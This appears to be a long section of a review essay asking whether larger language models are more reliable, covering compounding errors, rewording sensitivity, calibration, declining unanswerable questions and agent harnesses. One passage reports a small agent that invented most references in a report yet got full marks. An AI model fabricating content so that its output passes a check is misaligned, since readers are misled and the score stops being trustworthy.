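The argument for size is also strong for tasks that need no outside knowledge. By the formula for compounding errors, a model with 99% accuracy per step can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time, and a model with 99.9% accuracy can finish one of about 693 steps equally often. When errors are rare, this task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

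Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a point on a short test, but it doubles the length of task a model can complete, and another quarter of a point doubles it again. By this reasoning, a large model may be worth its price even if it barely beats a small one on short questions.

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment removes the advantage of extra knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one of the words and adds its number to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning.

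All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of diminishing. Even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a similar result, so the model's accuracy fell after its near-perfect first turn.

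Large models may be more reliable because they contain several internal routes to the same result, which average out errors. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by combining several outputs from one model, but this helped less than using a larger model. MAKER is a counterexample, since it got a cheap model through more than a million moves by voting on every move with a fresh prompt.

To find out why accuracy fell over time, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, larger models did better, and those above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Increasing model size therefore largely solves the problem of working with a long record. But errors in the record lowered accuracy even in the largest models, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha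 and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, or because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the prompt. Without thinking, larger models still had the problem. Removing old turns from the prompt reduced it, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

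Written reasoning made an even larger difference when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could add at most six numbers with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add more than 100. In the same test, two reasoning models from 2025 did better still, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 432 numbers and GPT-5 reaching 2,176. The reasoning models learned to reason at length through further training, so the improvement comes from changed weights as well as longer answers.

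Adding numbers is much simpler than most long jobs, where an agent chooses between many actions and can sometimes undo a mistake. A model that fails this test will probably struggle with such jobs, but passing it doesn't show that a model can do them.

### Stability under rewording

A dependable model should handle a request however the user phrases it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by extending IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The extended version, IFEval++, adds nine variants of each prompt. Three reword it, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

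Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model follows the rules in all ten versions. It resembles pass^10, except that the wording changes between attempts. The last column below gives the score a model would get if it had the same chance of success on every version of every prompt and the results were independent.

| Model | Original prompts | reliable@10 | Relative drop | If independent |
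|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

Larger models generally did better. The smallest Qwen3 lost 61.8% of its original score, while GPT-5 lost 18.3%. But a model that starts at 58% is bound to lose more when it has to succeed ten times, as the last column shows. Much of the difference between the two drops may therefore reflect the small model's lower accuracy rather than greater sensitivity to wording. Whatever the cause, a user would find the small model unreliable, since it followed all ten versions of fewer than a quarter of the prompts.

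Training can matter as much as size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 57.1% on reliable@10, while the newer Llama 3.3, at the same size, scored 71.0%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored higher than the 32-billion one. Dong and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain size, a model has enough parameters to be highly reliable on this kind of task.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 when Qwen3 had three attempts at each prompt, with a program picking one that followed the rules, and Llama had only one attempt. The comparison was unequal, and it relied on rules that a program can check perfectly. The program checked only those rules, so a blog post about sleep could pass if it was long enough, regardless of its content.

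*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, offers more direct evidence on sensitivity to wording. It compares several ways of training models on differently worded instructions so that their answers vary less. These methods change the weights, so they are not inference procedures, but the comparison shows how much training can reduce this sensitivity at a given model size.

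For each test question, Sadrieh measured how much a model's score varied between wordings. The best training methods cut this variance to about 0.06 in models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, roughly half its level under ordinary training. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the best methods kept it below 0.03. Sadrieh concludes that the training method matters, but within a range that model size largely sets.

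Sadrieh retrained all the weights of the small models but only a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Another measure, the gap between the best and worst wording across a whole dataset, shrank with size in the Llama models but grew in the Qwen models. Sadrieh tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

On average, 54% of the variation came from the combination of a particular wording and a particular question. A wording that worked well for one question often worked badly for another, so a developer can't remove most of the instability by finding one good prompt.

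### Long plans

When McClendon and colleagues gave a small model three roles, planning errors became its most common cause of failure. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) looked for the point where small models fall behind on such work. They wrote 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from following instructions without tools to making long plans under constraints that apply throughout. They ran 16 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5 on a simulated database with eight tools. The table shows the pass rates of four of the models.

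| Level | Granite 4, 3B | Ministral 3, 8B | Gemma 4, 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 84% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| One tool | 80% | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| Two tools in sequence | 56% | 84% | 72% | 82% |
| Choice based on a result | 16% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| Combining several sources | 4% | 16% | 32% | 42% |
| Long plan | 0% | 16% | 0% | 10% |

On runs matched for task and wording, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma passed 60.0% overall and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. The scores are this close partly because of one summary task, which accounted for all nine of GPT-5's failures on the simplest level. GPT-5 paraphrased terms that the checking program expected word for word. If those runs had passed, GPT-5 would have passed 63% overall.

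In one respect, the table supports the view that model size matters most. The 3-billion-parameter Granite is competitive on simple requests but falls far behind when a later step depends on an earlier result. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral keeps up on harder requests than Granite does, but drops well below GPT-5 when it has to combine several sources.

GPT-5 beat Gemma on long plans by a statistically significant margin, which Karmakar and Chatterjee see as the clearest advantage of a frontier model. But the evidence is thin, because this level has only five tasks and GPT-5 passed 5 of its 49 runs. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral scored higher than GPT-5, though the difference could be due to chance. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral did worse than the 8-billion one on every level and scored only 4% on long plans. Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that parameter count alone predicts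 an agent's ability poorly across model families. Newer OpenAI models have also overtaken GPT-5, so its 10% pass rate is weak evidence of what the largest models can do now.

Attempts to close the gap with better prompts give the size argument more support. When Karmakar and Chatterjee told four models to plan, then act, then submit an answer, all four did worse, by 5 to 33 points. Ministral lost the most because it followed an instruction not to use tools while planning, wrote a plan and then stopped. A different prompt, which insisted that the model submit its decision, raised Ministral's successes on one of the long tasks from zero to five in five runs. It made no difference for the other four models tested, including GPT-5. Ministral had been doing the work correctly but not submitting it, while the others failed earlier.

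### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more general version of the size argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that throughout seventy years of AI research, methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs modelled on how experts think, and Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton wrote that building in knowledge usually helps at first, but progress later stalls, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

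Supporters of larger models compare hand-written guides, roles and task splits to the rules written into old chess programs. They expect each new generation of models to make this work unnecessary. The planning prompt that made four models perform worse fits that view. The human-written skills in *SkillsBench*, which raised pass rates by nearly 17 points, are also consistent with it, because Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge brings early gains.

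Defenders of inference procedures reply that the essay supports their view too. Sutton named two methods that keep improving as computation grows, learning and search. Sampling many answers, exploring branching lines of reasoning and thinking for longer all use extra computation when the model runs, and none needs an expert to write down how to solve the problem. Snell and colleagues found that using computation this way could be more effective than using it on a model 14 times larger, at least on easy and medium questions.

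How much search can help depends on whether there is a way to recognise a good answer. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, so more search can keep improving results in both. Majority voting has no such check, and Bay and Yearick found that it usually settles within a few dozen attempts. A small model asked for the founding year of an obscure university could keep sampling indefinitely with no way to tell which of its answers was right.

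## Where larger models are not more reliable

A model that lacks a fact, such as a university's opening date, can still be dependable if its answer makes that clear. Larger models store more facts, but they are not necessarily better at indicating when they lack one, repeating a result or handling a reworded request, and each of these abilities needs separate evidence.

### An early warning from 2024

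The 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, compared models within several families as developers made them bigger and trained them further. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that the bigger, more refined models were more accurate, but that a larger share of their inaccurate responses were wrong answers rather than attempts to avoid the question. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the larger models did better on difficult tasks but tended to give plausible wrong answers to simpler questions instead of avoiding them.

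Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it gets wrong rather than declines can rise even while the number of wrong answers falls. Suppose a small model gets 40% of questions right, declines 40% and gets 20% wrong. A larger one gets 80% right, declines 5% and gets 15% wrong. Wrong answers make up a third of the small model's failures and three quarters of the larger model's. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but users seldom get a warning when it can't answer correctly.

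The study could not separate the effects of size and training. Developers had also trained the larger models more heavily to follow instructions and please human raters, and that training could make a model less likely to decline to answer.

### Reliability and accuracy in 14 agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. The models worked as agents on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser's team left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

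Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It then faced five rewordings of the instructions, rearranged data, and tools that failed 20% of the time. After finishing a task, it rated its own confidence.

Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a later summary covering 24 months, describes the same pattern.

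Within each company's product range, calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. "Size" here means a model's place in that range, such as Claude Haiku below Claude Opus, and models at different places can also differ in training.

The averages also hide large differences between measures. Nearly all the models handled failing tools and rearranged data well, but they differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA most had become worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

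### Consistent success and consistent failure

Because Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure gives full marks to a task that an agent always fails, a weak model can score well by failing predictably, as in this invented case:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 20% | 50% |
| Tasks it always fails | 60% | 20% |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 20% | 30% |
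| Consistency score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Tasks solved in all five of five runs | 21% | 51% |

The small model has the higher consistency score, but the large one is dependably right on more than twice as many tasks.

On GAIA, certain models became steadily more consistent as the tasks got harder, possibly because they reliably failed the hardest ones. Other models became less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Random sampling may also have contributed. The researchers turned it off where they could, but the reasoning models did not allow this, so those models had an extra source of variation.

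Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured repeatability on a narrower task. Models listed the rules and conditions in a prompt, then did so again. The score is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. On 18 shared prompts, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored 0.77 and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 0.39. The 675-billion-parameter Mistral scored 0.06 higher than the 8-billion-parameter one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two MiniMax models had only two prompts in common, and each scored a perfect 1 on both.

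A larger model can be much less repeatable than a smaller one from the same family, but only one of the three families showed this clearly, which isn't enough to establish a general pattern. Sarkar also compared the lists with the correct ones and found that the most repeatable models were not always the most accurate.

### Rewording and reformatting

Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy when IFEval++ varied the wording of its prompts, but among small models, size predicts this much less reliably. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026). They wrote five versions of each prompt and measured the difference in accuracy between the versions on which each model did best and worst, leaving out one version that had caused a scoring problem.

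The correlation between model size and this difference ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks, with positive values meaning that larger models were less stable. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with only ten models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.65 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The contrasts between individual models are stronger evidence. On SST-2, where a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive, accuracy varied by 3 points for the 3.1-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 8 points for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, and 50 points for the 7.2-billion-parameter Mistral.

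Much of the instability came from where the instruction was placed in the prompt. Moving it away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on both short-text benchmarks for all five models in the main comparison, but had little effect on longer reasoning questions. Developers can avoid this loss simply by keeping the instruction next to the text, but only if they write the prompt template themselves rather than passing on whatever users type.

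Scoring errors can easily make a model look less stable than it is. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on a science test, accuracy seemed to fall from 70–90% to 10–20%. Most of the drop occurred because their scoring program checked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or of its last line.

For questions about images, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, laid out the same answer options in 48 ways, such as "A." or "(a)", with commas or line breaks between them. On V*Bench, a test that uses high-resolution images, the lowest and highest scores were:

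| Model | Worst layout | Best layout | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 |

Changing the layout affected the larger model's score less than the smaller model's in the Qwen family, more in the Gemma family and equally in the GPT family. The larger Gemma and GPT models still scored higher with their worst layout than the smaller ones did with their best. Layout changed which model scored higher only in the Qwen family, where the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model was ahead in 7 of the 48 layouts.

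Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of this sensitivity to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Some tokenizers merge a bracket and a letter into one token, "(A", so the prompt never contains the separate "A" token that the model has to answer with. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps the letters separate, and Gemma 3 varied least of the seven models in their main comparison. Developers can use a tokenizer that does this with a model of any size.

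### False claims in long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the boldest claim against larger models, opening with the sentence "Bigger language models are less reliable." Chakrabarti had eleven open models from three families write long factual answers, and used Claude to check each claim by searching the web. He then estimated how often claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and the relative increase in that rate by the end.

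The table gives results for Qwen3 models on FActScore, a benchmark of short biographies. The last column is the product of the two estimates, which is approximately the rise in percentage points.

| Qwen3 model | Supported claims overall | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.7% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 1.7B | 13.4% | 90.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
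| 4B | 28.1% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 26 |
| 8B | 47.5% | 42.4% | 63.2% | 27 |
| 14B | 67.2% | 15.8% | 127.2% | 20 |
| 32B | 65.1% | 13.8% | 229.6% | 32 |

A reader would find the largest model's biographies far more reliable than the smallest model's, because 65.1% of their claims are supported, compared with 8.7%. The paper's title describes only the relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims within an answer. The largest model does worst by that measure, as its rate more than triples.

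The relative rise is also a poor measure for comparing models with such different starting rates. If 97% of a model's opening claims are unsupported, that rate can rise by only about 3%, whereas a rate of 13.8% can rise about sevenfold. In percentage points, the rise shows no clear trend from 4 billion parameters upwards. On a second benchmark, LongFact++, the same multiplication gives a rate of unsupported claims at the end of an answer of about 72% for the smallest Qwen3 and 28% for the largest.

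The other families don't all follow the pattern either. On FActScore, the relative rise was 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and 24.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version, although the second estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Chakrabarti's figures on how one false claim leads to another need similar care. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% between the two models, so the rate after an unsupported one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%.

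Still, the study shows that errors build up within a large model's answer, much as Sinha and colleagues found with running sums, so a correct first paragraph is weak evidence that the last one is correct. The later errors are also harder to detect. A common detection method samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. In Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, this signal was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in the run. There were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones.

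Chakrabarti reduced the build-up by running a stronger model alongside the first and suppressing words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims. Chakrabarti presents the method as a test of the mechanism rather than something to deploy, and a developer who chose a small model to save money would not want to run a larger one beside it.

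### Knowing when not to answer

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models decline questions that have no answer. They built 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another language model judged whether the models had declined to answer.

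The table averages eight of their results for each model, from four kinds of question about both terms and names. Lower figures are better.

| Model | Share of questions it failed to decline |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 21% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 13% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 9% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 18% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 15% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 71% |

Qwen3 improves up to 14 billion parameters and then gets much worse at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the 8-billion one, though the larger model is also a later version with different training. Two Gemma models of similar size from successive generations differ the most.

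Specialised training also changed reliability substantially at a fixed model size, sometimes for the worse. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that its developers had trained further on medicine failed to decline 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. Medical training raised the failure rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 67% to 76%, and legal training raised the rate on invented legal terms from 64% to 90%.

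However, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models also declined more questions about common, real things than most of the other models did, so their low rate was partly due to a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which a model declined to answer and found that 17% still contained false statements about related subjects.

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2025 that a small model may have less trouble knowing its limits. If it has learned no Māori, it can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to judge each time whether it knows enough. Many small models are still overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

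Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns nothing. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore encourage guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure.

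Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation firm, grades its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in this second way. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Zhou and colleagues used much the same ratio. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the previous version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

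A hypothetical model that answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 51% of the rest gets about 18% of all questions wrong. Another answers only 50% correctly but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest, so it gets 2% of all questions wrong. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the first model scores 47 and the second 48, so the model with fewer correct answers comes out slightly ahead.

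The companies don't disclose the sizes of these models, but general ability doesn't explain the differences. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same overall score across a range of tests. Artificial Analysis also reported that GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from 92%, while accuracy rose only modestly. A developer can evidently change how often a model guesses without changing its knowledge much.

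Small models can do very well on this measure. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12%. But a model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate shows that a small model can avoid guessing, not that it is useful.

### A ceiling that size cannot raise

Some errors occur because the request doesn't contain enough information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives every task a reliability ceiling,

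R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

X is the input and Y is the output the user wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is how many of those bits the input removes. Suppose the right output is one of 1,024 equally likely product codes, so H(Y) is 10 bits. If a customer's request narrows the choice to two codes, it removes 9 of those bits, and the ceiling is 0.9.

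Majumdar's proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. A model works from the input alone, so however many parameters it has, its output can't contain more information about the desired output than the input does.

A task's ceiling can fall below 1 because the model lacks context that someone could supply, such as a customer's order history, or because the task involves a question with no settled answer, such as which of two poems is better. A formal proof or a fully specified program has neither problem, so its ceiling is 1. Medical diagnosis lacks only context, so more tests can in principle raise its ceiling to 1. Creative writing has both problems, so its ceiling stays below 1 whatever the model receives. Retrieved documents, worked examples and tools all raise the ceiling by adding context.

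In the example, the ceiling is 0.9, but no model could choose the right code more than half the time, so the ceiling is not a maximum accuracy. The theorem also accounts only for information in the input, while a model can also use facts from its training. It therefore applies better to questions about a customer's account balance than to questions about a university's founding date, which a large model may have memorized.

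Majumdar compared top scores on public benchmarks as an illustration. On benchmarks where the best models' scores no longer differed much, those scores were nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing tests. The theory predicts this, but disagreement among the people or models grading the writing could also produce it.

When a request leaves out information needed to answer it, such as which product the user means, a larger model is no more reliable than a small one. Asking the user for that information will help both.

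### What follows size and what follows training

Factual accuracy follows model size most closely, even in long answers, where larger models make fewer false claims in total. Calibration and stability under rewording also tend to improve as a company's models get bigger, but two small models of similar size can differ by far more than a step up in size would explain. Parameter count is therefore a weak guide to calibration and stability, and testing the model directly is much better.

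A model's willingness to decline to answer depends mainly on its training. Gemma got much worse at declining between generations at a similar size, and OpenAI greatly reduced guessing in its models with little change in accuracy. Repeatability doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. Neither larger size nor recent training has reliably made models able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

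Inference procedures can therefore help with two of the weaknesses that size doesn't reliably fix. Voting can make a small model's answers more consistent, and a fixed prompt template can protect it from changes in wording. Neither method detects when the model lacks a fact. To handle missing facts, a developer has to choose a small model trained to decline when it lacks one, or supply the fact.

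## Whether weaker models gain more from the same procedure

A developer can use voting or a fixed prompt template with a large model as well as a small one, and the gap between them then narrows only if the small one gains more. If the small model's score rises from S₀ to S₁ and the large model's from L₀ to L₁, the gap shrinks by

(S₁ − S₀) − (L₁ − L₀).

The interaction is how much more a weaker model gains than a stronger one, and measuring it takes a crossed experiment, which tests both models with and without the procedure. It is harder to measure precisely than either model's gain because it combines four scores, each partly due to chance. On a test of 100 tasks with success rates near 50%, each score has a standard error (a typical chance deviation) of 5 points. If the four scores are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points, so anything below about 20 points could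 easily be luck. Giving every model the same tasks reduces the problem, but many crossed experiments on agents are still too small to detect a modest difference.

### Stopping a very small model from repeating itself

Agents built on very small models often fail by producing nothing. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* ran four models under five harnesses on 18 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or compiling a report, and used a program to score the files each run produced. Three of the models are from the Qwen3.5 family, and the fourth is IBM's Granite, which has 3.7 billion parameters. The study comes from the developers of Mingbird, one of the five harnesses, which they designed for small models.

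| Model | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.75B | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Qwen, 1.9B | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| Granite, 3.7B | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Qwen, 4.7B | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |
| Largest minus smallest | 0.304 | 0.721 | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.138 |

Switching from pi to Mingbird raises the smallest model's score by 0.49 and the largest model's by 0.075, so the gap between them narrows, partly because of the ceiling on scores. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to Mingbird widens the gap, because the largest model gains 0.82 and the smallest gains 0.65.

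The smallest model's score under Mingbird is also unstable. It originally scored 0.664, but two repeats of the same set-up gave 0.503 and 0.431. The largest model scored 0.988 and 0.980 in its repeats, so the gap between the two models under Mingbird could be as wide as 0.549. The developers did not rerun pi with either model.

They had expected Mingbird's advantage to come from its completion check. When a model marks its task as finished, the harness runs six tests on the model's files before accepting the work. Switching off all six tests lowered the score by 0.080 for the smallest model and 0.117 for the next smallest, and made almost no difference for the two largest. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero.

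A much simpler rule in Mingbird, which blocks a tool call that the model keeps repeating, seems to matter more. Without this rule, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model produced a file only when the rule was on, and the reverse never happened. The developers warn that they can't separate the effect from noise, because a rerun changes this model's score on a single task by 0.37 on average. That may be too cautious, because random shifts on single tasks partly cancel out, and the average over all tasks never moved by more than 0.233 between repeats.

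One run shows why the rule helps. Under pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder with a badly written command, got an error, and kept trying until its context window was full. It made 274 such calls, 273 of them identical. On the same task, Mingbird disabled the model's repeated call and cleared its context, and the model then wrote the file and scored 0.786. Larger models get stuck like this less often. Repetition was rarely the main cause of failure in the 8-billion-parameter agent that McClendon and colleagues studied.

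These scores measure whether an agent delivers complete files, which is a limited kind of reliability. The smallest model under Mingbird invented 22 of the 28 references in one report, which still received full marks. Two human reviewers checked 34 outputs with perfect scores, and both judged the content of eight to be wrong.

### Why the trend with size remains unsettled

Mingbird's developers also calculated how much the choice of harness matters as models grow. The answer depends on how they measured it:

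| Measure | Change per tenfold increase in size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best harness minus worst | +0.198 | −0.078 to +0.476 |
| The same without mini-SWE-agent | +0.011 | −0.302 to +0.257 |
| Mingbird minus goose | −0.195 | −0.494 to +0.100 |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | −0.591 | −0.836 to −0.251 |

The first measure seems to rise because mini-SWE-agent does badly at every model size, while the best harness improves. The last measure clearly falls, but the best rival changes from goose to pi as model size increases, and pi improves faster with size than Mingbird does. By 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird and goose both have perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, which hides any remaining difference between them on those tasks.

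The results are uneven in the middle of the size range because the Granite model comes from another family and behaves differently under several harnesses. The two smallest models are also less compressed, at about 8 bits per parameter compared with about 4 for the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The developers conclude that four sizes can't settle whether a harness matters more or less as models grow. They say a better test would need harder tasks, no harness that fails at every size, and either two model families at each size or a single family throughout.

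### Harnesses that do part of the work

A harness can close the gap completely by taking the decisions away from the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which an agent downloads trade records, retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original harness did all of this itself. On one task, seven models, from Claude Fable 5 down to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, submitted identical data and got perfect scores. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, while two frontier models scored 97.5.

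Zhang and colleagues then gave the decisions back to the models. Four of the seven, including Claude Haiku 4.5, still had perfect scores, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4 and the Llama model to zero. By the interaction formula, the original harness greatly helped the weakest models, but it did so by making the decisions for them, so it no longer mattered which model was used. Gowda's scene editor did much the same when ordinary code took over the search for objects.

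*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) tested a less extreme case. A large model, Kimi K3, wrote a harness by studying the failures of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and the researchers then used the same harness with stronger models. One benchmark asks which starting materials could produce a given molecule. The harness includes one tool for this that lists candidates from a library of known reactions and another that checks whether the atoms balance. The table shows success rates on 100 tasks. The last two columns show the results when each model instead reviews its own steps.

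| Model | Plain harness | Tuned harness | Self-review, no guidance | Self-review with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 12% | 38% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.6, 35B | 16% | 48% | 12% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% | 32% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% | 53% | 67% |

The two Qwen models gained 26 and 32 points from the tuned harness, compared with 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap narrowed. But the harness removed a similar share of every model's failures, between 30% and 38%.

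The pattern was similar on two other benchmarks. On spreadsheet tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 8 points from a tuned harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1 each. On AppWorld, the small model gained 21 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 16, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had started at 96%, lost 2. Averaged over all three benchmarks, the gap between the small model and GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 53 points to 40, but the small model still failed 3.2 times as often, compared with 3.3 times before tuning.

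These results favour the small model in one respect, because Kimi K3 built the harness around the small model's mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol might have gained more from a harness built around its own mistakes.

### Harnesses that ask too much

Other harnesses leave all the work to the model and add instructions about how to do it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three of these on five models, and Starace published his predictions before collecting the data. ReAct, the simplest, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater harness, one copy of the model plans, a second does the work, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, and a fresh copy carries it out.

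Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. A software fault ended 314 attempts by the Claude models early. Where two figures appear, the first counts those attempts as failures and the second leaves them out.

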